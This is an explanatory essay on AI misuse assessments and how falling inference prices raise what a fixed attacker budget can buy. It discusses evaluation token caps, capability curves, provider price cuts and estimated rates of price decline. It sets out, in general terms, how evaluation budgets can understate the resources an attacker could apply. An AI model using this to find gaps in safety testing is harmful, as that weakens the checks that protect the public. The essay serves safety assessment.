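# Falling inference prices and the attacker budget assumed in AI misuse assessments

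## Misuse assessments and the budget they assume

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tries to estimate how much harm someone could do with it on purpose. The company, or an outside tester working with it, gives the model tasks that resemble parts of a cyberattack or of making a biological weapon, and judges from the results what a malicious user would gain. This judgement, called a misuse assessment, rests on assumptions about the malicious user, including how much they can spend on running the model.

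What an attacker's assumed budget can buy depends on the date, even when an assessment doesn't state one. The price of AI of a given quality has fallen several-fold or more each year, so a sum that buys too little use of a model to be dangerous at release may buy enough a year later. Some researchers have concluded that assessors should allow for this decline in advance. How much to allow is harder to settle, partly because these researchers are not all referring to the same price.

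### What an assessment judges

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline published by the American standards agency NIST, offers one way to organise a misuse assessment. A developer first draws up threat profiles, each consisting of an actor, the chain of tasks that actor must complete to do harm, the tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm. For each profile, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Only the marginal risk counts, meaning the risk the model adds to what the actor could already do with other available tools. The Institute also tells developers to consider the actor's capacity to do harm and whether the model would make the harmful activity cheaper.

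The same model can help one actor a great deal and another hardly at all. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the harmful outcome to a gate and the actor's resources to a ladder with missing rungs. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs, while a novice has few. The model can supply some of the missing ones, such as an explanation of uranium enrichment, but not others, such as a centrifuge.

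Developers use capability thresholds to turn assessments into decisions. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists these thresholds among the common elements of twelve developers' published safety policies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels: "High", where a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", where it could open unprecedented new ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

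A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

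That definition doesn't specify a budget. A model that could break into a hardened system with $10 million of computing and one that could do it with $100 would both seem to qualify. Money becomes a factor when testers check whether a model can do it, because they must decide how long to let it try.

Much of the testing also happens early in a model's life. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It assesses a later version if that version is meaningfully more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. A price cut alone would not meet that condition, because it doesn't change the model. DeepMind keeps a safety margin by setting alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level, and it may test more often if rapid progress makes the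 margin look too thin. That margin may or may not be large enough to cover the effect of a year of falling prices.

### Tokens, prices and caps

Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. AI companies measure and sell it in tokens, pieces of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word. Customers typically pay one rate per million tokens for the input a model reads and a higher rate for the output it writes. Output includes any reasoning the model produces before it answers. A model working as an agent takes a step, looks at the result and then takes another, rereading much of its own history each time, so the number of tokens grows quickly. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can copy and run, pays for hardware instead of a list price, but that cost can also be expressed per token.

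Suppose a provider charges $5 per million tokens, for both input and output, and an attacker has $1,000 to spend on one harmful goal. That $1,000 is the attacker budget, and it buys 200 million tokens on the model's release day. Some months later, the provider cuts the price to $1 per million, so the same budget buys a billion tokens of the same model. The budget multiplier, the number of times more tokens the same dollars buy than at release, is five.

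Testers work with a different quantity, the evaluation budget, which is the most a model may use on each attempt at a task. They need a limit on steps, tokens, time or money because an agent that cannot solve a problem may keep trying until somebody stops it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular explain in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that such caps also keep tests affordable and make results comparable. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, testing one model in one configuration on a hundred tasks, with five attempts at each, would take 500 runs and cost $5,000.

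A cap on tokens is harmless if the model would have got no further with more. AISI and Irregular describe this as the implicit assumption behind the usual limits, and found that it was breaking down for recent models on cyber tasks. Evaluators can check it by drawing a capability curve, which plots a model's success rate against the tokens or dollars spent on a task. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) add in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the expensive end of the curve is relevant to what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the cheap end to misuse by people with less money. A fall in price moves people along the curve, so others can come to afford what only the well-resourced could afford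 when the model was released.

The evaluation budget and the attacker budget are easy to confuse. In the invented case, 200 million tokens would allow four attempts of 50 million each, and a billion would allow twenty. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would rise from about 19% to about 64%. A tester who looked only at single attempts would see a 5% success rate on both dates. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason, so the rise would probably be smaller.

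The U.S. AI Safety Institute already recommends that evaluators account for any gap between the resources they use to get a model's best performance and the resources a threat actor could apply. The recommendation doesn't set a date for measuring that gap, however, and the gap may be much larger a year after release than on release day.

### The argument in four premises

The case for looking ahead runs as follows.

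1. The risk from a model depends on what an attacker can do with a given sum while the model is available.
2. The price the attacker pays falls during that time.
3. The same sum therefore buys more tokens later than it does at release.
4. More tokens raise the attacker's chance of success.

Hence the assessment should assume more tokens than the sum buys on release day.

In a note on ways to measure the ability of AI agents, METR (2026) writes s(x) for the score an agent reaches with expenditure x. Here x is measured in tokens, B is the attacker budget in dollars, and p(t) is the price of a token t years after release. An assessment made with release-day prices uses s(B/p(0)). According to the argument, it should use s(B/p(t)) for every t in the projection window, which is the period over which the assessor means to count price declines. The ratio p(0)/p(t) is the budget multiplier. The argument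 holds only if B stays fixed, p falls and s rises with x.

Each premise could be false. Money for inference may not be what limits the attacker. Someone who wants to make a pathogen but has no laboratory gains little from five times as many tokens, and a state agency may already have all the tokens it can use. If other tools do the same job at the same price, the model's marginal risk does not grow, even if the same budget buys more tokens. A provider might also close a suspicious account long before the attacker has spent the money.

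The price may not fall for the attacker in question. Customers can reach a closed model only through its provider, which may keep the list price unchanged until it retires the model. An attacker using that model would then pay the same price even as prices elsewhere fall. The attacker could switch to a cheaper model of equal ability, but the extra tokens would then come from a model that the assessment did not cover. Past price declines may also be a poor guide to future ones. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from the research group Epoch AI, raises the possibility that the decline will slow. It also suggests that part of the measured decline may be an artefact of benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on these standard sets of test problems.

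A fixed budget buys more tokens only if the price per token falls. People often quote the cost of completing a task instead, which can fall because a newer model uses fewer tokens at the same price per token. The same budget then buys more completed tasks but no more tokens. An assessor who measured the newer model's efficiency and then also credited the attacker with extra tokens would count one improvement twice. Token bills may also be only part of the expense. METR argues that expenditure should ideally include everything, such as the cost of running an experiment, and cheaper tokens don't reduce that cost.

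Spending more tokens may not raise a model's success rate. AISI reports that extra computing seems to help most where an agent can check its own work, as in coding and hacking, and may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. McFadyen and colleagues found one clear plateau, on a set of medical conversations called HealthBench, where every model they tested stopped improving within the usual budget. They caution that the models might have done better with a different set-up.

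The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the four premises, that nobody repeats the assessment when prices change. The provider of a closed model could retest it after each large price cut, and tighten its safeguards or withdraw it if the result was bad. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do either for copies already downloaded, so it matters more that the assessment at release accounts for future price cuts.

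### Where the idea comes from

Ben Cottier, a researcher at Epoch AI, discussed the two main factors in a short talk in May 2025, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025). The first is that reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps, do better on many tasks the more one spends on running them. The second is the falling price of running a model at a given level of performance, such as doing at least as well as GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions. These prices had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Cottier thought it unclear whether prices would keep falling this fast, but was fairly confident that a new capability would quickly become much cheaper once the best models had it.

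Cottier saw this as a reason to pay for expensive tests. Thorough and timely evaluation might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year, but without it, Cottier argued, people would struggle to foresee the effects of abilities that many users could soon afford. The talk did not mention attackers, but its lesson that expensive results can be expected to become cheap applies equally to misuse. Applying it to a particular model and a particular attacker requires the further premises listed above.

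Noam Brown of OpenAI explicitly linked falling prices to safety in *RL for LLMs*, slides for a 2026 Stanford course. Brown wrote that "Capabilities that cost $1M today might cost $100 next year", and that large-scale test-time compute (heavy spending on inference for a single task) lets people anticipate what future models will do and prepare. Brown also recommended that safety evaluations project test-time compute, meaning that they estimate results at larger budgets than the testers used. Brown's second reason for this was that some attackers, above all states, can already outspend the testers, which would be true even if prices never changed. Brown took up the wider theme in *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a conference workshop in April 2026. The abstract of Brown's later conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, proposes updating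 preparedness frameworks for "realistic high-compute use" but does not mention prices.

A fall from $1 million to $100 in one year is a factor of 10,000, about eleven times the top of Cottier's range. Brown wrote "might", and the slide's figures are not based on a measurement, so they are best read as an illustration, not an estimate. The choice of factor still matters a great deal. If prices fell 9-fold in a year, the attacker's $1,000 would buy as much as $9,000 did at release. It would buy as much as $900,000 did after a 900-fold fall, and as much as $10 million did after Brown's 10,000-fold fall.

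AISI made the same point in passing in a July 2026 post, which argued that testers should report capability curves instead of single scores. The post said that as the cost per token falls, larger budgets come within reach, and capabilities that were once prohibitively expensive may no longer be. It gave no rate or date, but it did refer to the cost per token, which is the quantity needed to convert prices into tokens. Cottier described the cost of running whichever model reaches a given score, and Brown described the cost of a capability, however it is obtained. Someone assessing a single model therefore cannot work out how much of it $1,000 will buy next year by simply multiplying by 9, 900 or 10,000.

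## Which price is falling: one model, one level of capability, or the frontier

An assessor who wants to know how much use of a particular model $1,000 will buy next year needs the single-model price, which is the cost of running that model over time. Most published declines, including Cottier's 9-fold to 900-fold, are in the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given score. A third measure, the frontier price, is the cost of running whichever model is the most capable at the time.

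All prices here are per million tokens. The single-model price is the price of one model, tracked over time. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at a given time among all models on sale that reach a set score on a chosen test. The frontier price is the price of the model with the highest score at that time. "Model" here means one fixed set of parameters, because companies often sell several versions, known as snapshots, under one name and at different prices.

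The three prices are equal on the day a company releases a model that beats all others, and then they separate. While that model is on sale, the fixed-capability price at its score cannot exceed its own price, because it is one of the candidates. The fixed-capability price falls whenever anyone sells an equally good model for less, and rises only if the cheapest candidate becomes more expensive or is no longer sold. The frontier price becomes the new model's price whenever a new model takes the lead.

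Between July and September 2026, OpenAI's price for GPT-5.5 stayed the same, while its price for equal capability fell and its price for its most capable model rose. In July, GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, or $11.25 per million at the blend analysts often use, three parts input to one part output. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that Terra, the middle model of the new GPT-5.6 family, matched GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. OpenAI cut Terra's price by a further 20% the next day. On the same blend, the prices on OpenAI's *Pricing* page in September came to $4.50 for Terra and still $11.25 for GPT-5.5. By then, OpenAI's most capable model had changed from GPT-5.6 Sol, at about $11.25, to GPT-6 Astra, at $20. So $1,000 bought 89 million tokens of GPT-5.5 in both July and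 September, but by September it also bought 222 million tokens of an equally capable model, or only 50 million of the most capable one.

Whether the frontier price is rising or falling also depends on whether it is measured per token or per task. Per token, Astra's $20 is well below the $37.50 that OpenAI charged for GPT-4, its best model in early 2023. Per task, the price has risen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the token prices of the time. The cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, while the cost of a fixed score fell about 5-fold to 10-fold. Both can be true because the best models are larger and reason at greater length. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but the next small gain in score takes 100 times as much inference, the best result costs 10 times as much.

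The bill for running an agent can also fall while list prices stay the same. When Anthropic replaced its top public model, Claude Fable 5, with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the base price at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. It also charged 75% less for rereading text the model had already processed, as Exame's *Anthropic mira empresas com novos modelos do Claude mais baratos e controlados* (2026) reported. If rereading cost $1 per million tokens before the cut, the bill for an agent run with 45 million reread tokens, 4 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens would fall from $135 to about $101.

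### GPT-4 from launch to retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). Microsoft, which also sold access to the model, charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens from 1 April. OpenAI listed the same prices in April 2024 and again in September 2026.

Two snapshots carried the name. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, OpenAI shut down the original on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 snapshot to shut down on 23 October 2026. By November, the page no longer listed the June snapshot among upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with that date. The September 2026 price is for the June snapshot, which cost $37.50 on the usual blend at release and the same 39 months later, according to Epoch AI's price data. Its annual decline factor, the number by which a price is divided each year, was therefore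 1.

The price of matching GPT-4's scores fell very quickly over part of that time. The table shows this price for two tests in Epoch AI's data, in blended dollars per million tokens. GPT-4 scored 33% on the set of PhD-level science questions and 86% on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam.

| Date | GPT-4 itself | Cheapest match, science | Cheapest match, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $37.50 | $37.50 (GPT-4) | $37.50 (GPT-4) |
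| November 2023 | $37.50 | $15.00 (GPT-4 Turbo) | $15.00 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| March 2024 | $37.50 | $0.50 (Claude 3 Haiku) | $15.00 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| December 2024 | $37.50 | $0.12 (Phi 4) | $2.19 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| February 2025 | $37.50 | $0.12 (Phi 4) | $0.18 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The price of matching GPT-4's science score fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or roughly 27-fold a year, based on the first and last prices alone. Epoch AI's fitted trend, which also uses the models in between, is 40-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 fell about 17-fold a year on the general-knowledge test and about 78-fold a year on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The price itself also depends on the test, and in December 2024 it was 18 times higher on one test than on another.

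Matching a model's score on one benchmark is also easier than matching everything the model can do. By June 2023, a version of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had already passed GPT-4's HumanEval score at $3.25, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 68% on the general-knowledge exam, so an attacker who needed all of GPT-4's abilities would not have got them at that price.

When GPT-4 launched, an attacker with $1,000 could buy about 27 million tokens. A year later, the same budget still bought 27 million GPT-4 tokens, or about 53 million at the half price OpenAI by then offered customers willing to wait up to 24 hours for an answer. An assessor who had applied the 27-fold factor at launch would have projected about 720 million. The $1,000 would have bought 2 billion tokens of Claude 3 Haiku, which matched GPT-4's science score but was a different company's model with its own safeguards.

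### What makes an unchanged model cheaper

The price of a token is roughly the hourly cost of the hardware divided by the number of tokens it serves in an hour, plus the seller's markup. An unchanged model can get cheaper only if at least one of those three terms changes. In an earlier online post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues distinguished innovations that let a model reach a given quality with fewer active parameters (the ones it uses for each token) from innovations that lower the cost of running each parameter. The first kind requires a new model, while many of the second kind work on a model that already exists.

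Newer chips are the simplest case. They do the same arithmetic for about 30% less each year, which divides the cost by 1.4.

Better serving software lets the same chips produce more tokens. OpenAI described several such gains for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Engineers spread requests more evenly so that fewer chips sat idle, though OpenAI gave no figure for this gain. They also had the model rewrite its own kernels, the low-level programs that carry out its arithmetic, and this and related kernel work cut the cost of serving by 20%. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all at once instead of producing each token in turn. A better draft model made token generation over 15% more efficient. If the kernel and draft-model gains multiply, they come to about 1.4-fold.

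Quantization stores each of a model's parameters in fewer bits, so the chip has less data to move for every token. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) reports that in early 2025 one host, Deep Infra, charged $0.20 per million tokens for an 8-bit version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and $0.27 for the ordinary version. It adds that some hosts may quantize models without telling their customers. A quantized model only approximates the model that the assessors tested, and its capability curve may be slightly lower.

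The markup can also fall, through competition or because a provider decides to cut its price. MIRI guessed that OpenAI first sold GPT-4 at between 1 and 10 times what it cost to serve. If so, competition could have made it at most 10 times cheaper in total. Gundlach and colleagues pointed out that these reductions stop when the price reaches the competitive level, whereas technical progress may continue for longer.

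For the technical part, the research firm Gartner expects that running a trillion-parameter model will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, according to IT-Online. A tenfold fall in five years is about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, $1,000 spent one year after a model's release would buy as much as $1,600 did at release, and $1,000 spent after two years would buy as much as $2,500 did. This is an industry forecast rather than a measurement, and it is an imperfect guide to the price of a single model. It counts improvements in model design, which an existing model cannot adopt. It also concerns providers' costs, and Gartner doesn't expect providers to pass all of the savings on to business customers. But because it holds model size constant, it is a closer guide to the single-model price than any of the figures for matching a score.

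### Closed models: long flat stretches and a few sharp cuts

GPT-4's stable price was typical of closed models. In data covering April 2024 to November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a closed model's price changing.

Some reported price cuts are new models released at lower prices. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that in August 2024 OpenAI halved GPT-4o's input price and cut its output price by a third. The lower prices, $2.50 for input and $10 for output, applied to a new snapshot. The original May 2024 snapshot still cost $5 and $15 in September 2026. Customers could switch quickly, but a misuse assessment of the May snapshot did not automatically cover the August one.

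Providers sometimes make large cuts to the price of an existing model. GPT-3's price fell from $60 to $20 per million tokens between November 2021 and September 2022, according to Epoch AI's data. Google cut the price of Gemini 1.5 Flash by about 75% in August 2024, three months after release. Epoch AI's table lists the reduced price, $0.13, under the model's May release date, so the cut looks like the release of a cheap new model.

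The sharpest recent case is GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026, three weeks after launch. That cut gives a budget multiplier of 5, compared with 1.25 for Terra's 20% cut. OpenAI did not cut the price of Sol, the most capable of the three, that day. OpenAI attributed the cuts to efficiency, and Axios also noted pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. The software gains that OpenAI quantified would explain only a 1.4-fold cut, so some of Luna's 5-fold cut probably came from unquantified improvements or a lower markup.

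Price cuts can also be temporary. By September, OpenAI was selling Sol at promotional prices of $4 and $20, and it later said the promotion would end on 30 November. An attacker who waited for a further cut might have had to pay more instead.

For a closed model, the record supports a central assumption that the list price won't change, with a fivefold cut as a plausible bad case. An annual rate doesn't describe this well, because the provider cuts the price in one step, on a date it chooses. Retesting the model before each cut would address this more directly than guessing at release how large the cut will be.

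### Open-weight models: cheaper hosts and uncertain trends

When anyone may run a model, an attacker can choose the cheapest host. MIRI compared hosts' prices in December 2024 and January 2025. For Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family, the cheapest host charged $0.90 per million tokens, the median $3.50 and the most expensive $9.50. Prices for the 70B version ranged from $0.20 to $2.90. On the same day, the same budget bought almost four times as many 405B tokens from the cheapest host as from the median one. An assessor who starts from a typical price would therefore overestimate the attacker's price by a factor as large as a year or more of decline at most of the rates above. The lowest price is the safer starting point, although the cheapest hosts may be slower or less reliable, and some may be selling at a loss.

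There is less evidence on how these prices change after release. In Epoch AI's data, the price of Llama 2 7B fell from $0.20 to $0.13 between December 2023 and April 2024, and the price of the 13B version fell from $0.35 to $0.22. At that rate, prices would fall three- to fourfold in a year. Llama 3.1 405B cost $2.70 at Deep Infra in August 2024, a few weeks after its release, and $0.90 at the cheapest host about five months later. That is a threefold fall, or less if another host was cheaper than Deep Infra in August.

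All of these observations come from the first year or so of a model's life, when hosts are still tuning their software and undercutting one another. They don't show that prices would keep falling threefold a year in the second or third year, and Gartner's 1.6 may be closer to the later rate. Prices also sometimes rise, as Gundlach and colleagues saw in their data, generally because cheap hosts had stopped offering an old model. They left these increases out of their estimates, which was reasonable for measuring progress, but a price series for one ageing model should include them.

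### Token and GPU indices in 2026

Two widely reported indices of token prices fell by about half during 2026. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that an index from the data company Silicon Data dropped from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October. An index from Ramp, which manages corporate spending, covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and was down 48% from its February peak of $1.22. These declines alone do not show that an attacker's money went twice as far by the autumn.

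Both indices average over what customers bought, so they move when customers switch models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that frontier models' share of usage among Ramp's customers fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. If frontier tokens cost $10 and all others $1 (invented prices), that shift alone would lower the average by 12%, from $5.77 to $5.05, with every price unchanged. Longer agent runs lower it further, because a larger share of their tokens are earlier text read again at a lower price. Price cuts, including Luna's, also account for part of the decline, and the indices don't separate these three causes.

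The same mixing can also push an average price up. Silicon Data's index nearly doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile*. Neither GPT-4's list price nor the price of reaching GPT-4's scores doubled in those months. Silicon Data has warned against reading the index as a price tag. The index also can't serve as the price of a fixed level of capability, because the quality of the average token changes with the mix.

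Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that the rental price of GPUs, the chips that run most models, rose in 2026 while token prices fell. A rental index tracks the price of a constant unit, an hour of a chip's time. Converting that into the price of a model also requires knowing how many tokens of that model the chip can serve in an hour, which depends on the software.

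This matters to an attacker who rents machines and runs an open-weight model privately, perhaps to avoid a provider's monitoring. Suppose a machine costs $2 an hour to rent and serves 2 million tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost $1. If the rent rises to $3, the attacker's software must serve 3 million tokens an hour to keep the cost per token the same. This attacker's budget multiplier could be below 1 even in a year when the token indices halved. Someone who already owns the hardware is largely unaffected by the rent. Customers of a commercial host are in between, because the host can absorb the higher rent for a while, raise its price, or drop the model.

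### Who answers for a cheaper successor

Attackers have no reason to stay with one model, so the single-model price is not enough. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Luna performs on a par with the frontier models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task.

Suppose a harmful project would have needed $10,000 of inference on one of those earlier models, A. An attacker with $1,000 could not have afforded it. If the 6-cent ratio held for such work, a year later the project would cost about $600 on a newer model, B, and the same attacker could afford it without any change in A's price. However, OpenAI's figure concerns ordinary tasks, and B's safeguards might stop the attacker anyway. Should A's assessors have accounted for the project's lower cost on B?

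On a strict marginal-risk view, they should not. When A comes out, its marginal risk is the risk with A available minus the risk without it. When B comes out, its marginal risk is the risk with both available minus the risk with A alone. The two differences add up to the total added risk. In the example, A adds nothing for the $1,000 attacker and B adds the whole project. Holding A back would not have helped if B was coming regardless.

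This accounting is sound, but it relies on somebody assessing B properly, and there are two reasons to doubt that. First, frontier models get the most thorough tests, and B is not a frontier model because it only matches last year's best scores. Second, the price may fall through ten models instead of one, each a little cheaper than the last. If attackers' budgets vary, each release lets a few more people afford the project, and each assessor can truthfully report a small addition to the risk. Measuring every model against a baseline from a fixed past date would show the total increase in risk, but it would also attribute to the tenth developer the risk added by the first nine.

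Alternatively, A's release may be part of the reason B exists. Developers can distill a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs, but they can do this to a rival's model only once they have access to it. With open weights, they can also compress or retrain the model directly. Gundlach and colleagues mention distillation as one possible reason the price of high scores has fallen faster than that of low scores, but they did not measure how much it contributed.

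If this is right, A's assessment should count the time by which A's release brought B forward. If B would have taken 18 months without A's release and took 12 with it, the assessment should include six months in which the project costs $600. This time is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, but a rival's release schedule can give a rough upper limit. If a rival was going to release a similar model four months after A, B's developers could have learned from that model instead, so A's release probably brought B forward by no more than about four months.

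Some of the ways A makes AI cheaper don't belong in this sum. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve the software that serves its models, and a company can do that with a model it never releases. Such savings come from building A and would be the same without a public release, so they don't bear on the decision to release it.

Blame matters much less to the people who would have to deal with the attack. A hospital's security team needs to know roughly when an attacker with $1,000 will be able to carry out the project with some model, whether or not it is A. The fixed-capability price is the right one for that estimate, but not for working out how much of A the attacker can buy. Cottier's and Brown's arguments are mostly about the security team's question.

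A's testers are well placed to give that warning because they may be the first to see what $10,000 of inference can do. They could publish the forecast without treating it as a reason to withhold A. They would need to keep it separate from their estimate of A's own risk, which should rest on the single-model price plus whatever months of B they attribute to A's release. If they combined the two into one large multiplier, readers could not tell whether withholding A would have made a difference.

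## How fast the price of a fixed capability has fallen

Published estimates of how fast the price of a fixed capability falls range from under 2-fold to 900-fold a year. A security team needs such a rate to forecast when an attacker with $1,000 could afford a project that now costs $10,000. The attacker could afford it in a little over three years if the price falls 2-fold a year, or in about four months if it falls 900-fold a year.

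Much of this spread comes from the studies measuring different things. The cost of reaching a set score on a whole test is closest to what an attacker pays for, and it falls roughly 5-fold to 13-fold a year in the broadest estimates. But nearly all of that evidence comes from exam questions, games and coding problems, and parts of an attack may get cheaper more slowly.

### Prices per token

Cottier's range of 9-fold to 900-fold comes from a 2025 analysis by four researchers at Epoch AI. They used six benchmarks covering general knowledge, PhD-level science, mathematics, programming and users' votes on which model answers better. On each benchmark they chose milestones, such as GPT-4's score. For each milestone, they listed the models that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices to get the annual decline factor.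 The prices date from November 2021 to February 2025.

The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on the general-knowledge exam fell from $2.00 to $0.07 per million tokens in 19 months, or about 9-fold a year, which is among the slowest declines. The fastest decline, close to 900-fold a year, was in the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. That estimate is based on only four data points. The price fell about 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the annual figure assumes that it would have kept falling at that pace for another five months. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines were also the most recent, so it is less clear that they will last.

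With so few data points, the estimated rate of decline also depends on how the line is fitted. For GPT-4's score on the programming test HumanEval, a line through only the first and last prices gives a 78-fold fall per year, while a line fitted to all seven prices gives about 36-fold.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access several hundred models. It groups models by their combined score on eight tests and tracks the lowest input price in each group. For models in GPT-4's class, that price fell about 1,000-fold in two years, or 32-fold a year. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 40-fold a year for GPT-4's science score, but the two studies use many of the same list prices, so neither independently confirms the other.

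Price comparisons that ignore quality can make the decline look slower. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold fall from GPT-3's $60 in June 2020 to Google's $0.10 input price for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is only about 4-fold a year, but Gemini 2.0 Flash is far better than GPT-3, so the price of GPT-3's own capabilities fell faster.

### Prices per task

A lower token price saves less if the newer model needs more tokens, as reasoning models often do. If tokens become 10 times cheaper and a task takes four times as many of them, the task becomes only 2.5 times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this by pricing whole benchmark runs. For each model they used the lowest price on record, from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

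log(C) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Y) + β₂ · t + ε

Here C is the cost of running the benchmark, Y is the model's score as a fraction, and t is the date in years. β₀ sets the general level of cost, and β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs. β₂ measures how the cost of the same score changes each year, so the annual decline factor is e^(−β₂). ε covers all other variation in cost, such as one developer charging more than another for similar quality. On GPQA Diamond, β₂ is about −1.67, so the cost of the same score falls by a factor of about 5.3 each year.

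The logit of a score Y is the logarithm of Y/(1 − Y). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further changes in score are harder to achieve, so a rise from 90% to 95% equals a rise from 50% to about 68%.

The main sample leaves out any model that was both worse and more expensive to run than an earlier one. The table gives the annual decline factor for this best-value sample, for the open-weight models in it, and for all models. AIME here is a mock version of an American school mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems.

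| Benchmark | Best-value models (90% interval) | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) | too few models | 1.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the best-value results as a 5-fold to 10-fold fall in price per year. The figure for software is much less reliable than the other two, because it rests on 13 data points and its interval includes a price rise.

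The equation also uses a single rate of price decline for all scores, but the rate differed between them. The researchers fitted separate bands of GPQA Diamond scores and found that the price fell 1.7-fold a year in the lowest band and 31-fold in the highest.

Erol and colleagues tracked the cost-of-pass, the average spending needed to get one correct answer. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in five has a cost-of-pass of 50 cents. This measure fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark, MATH 500, and 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024. These rates differ almost eightfold even though both tests cover mathematics, so neither is a reliable guide to how fast the cost of computer intrusion is falling.

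The decline was faster still on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code, sees how well it worked and tries again. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task. Two years later, Llama 3.3 70B could match its score for about $0.0014. Across all score levels, the cost halved about every two months, or fell about 64-fold a year.

That figure also depends on how one fits the line. Minimising the errors in cost gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or a 33-fold fall per year, while minimising the errors in date gives 1.7 months, or 146-fold. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with only about a year of data, the same two methods give 31-fold and more than 3,000-fold. Prices clearly fell in both cases, but a year of data is too little to estimate the rate reliably.

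### Estimates from late 2026

Epoch AI updated its analysis in September 2026 with *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which estimates that the price of a fixed capability has fallen 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the part of Epoch AI's curve before 2023 is an extrapolation, so the 13-fold rate is based on about three years of data.

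The most widely shared example is a price drop much faster than the average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold drop according to Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. The price therefore fell over 80-fold a year, about six times Epoch AI's average rate.

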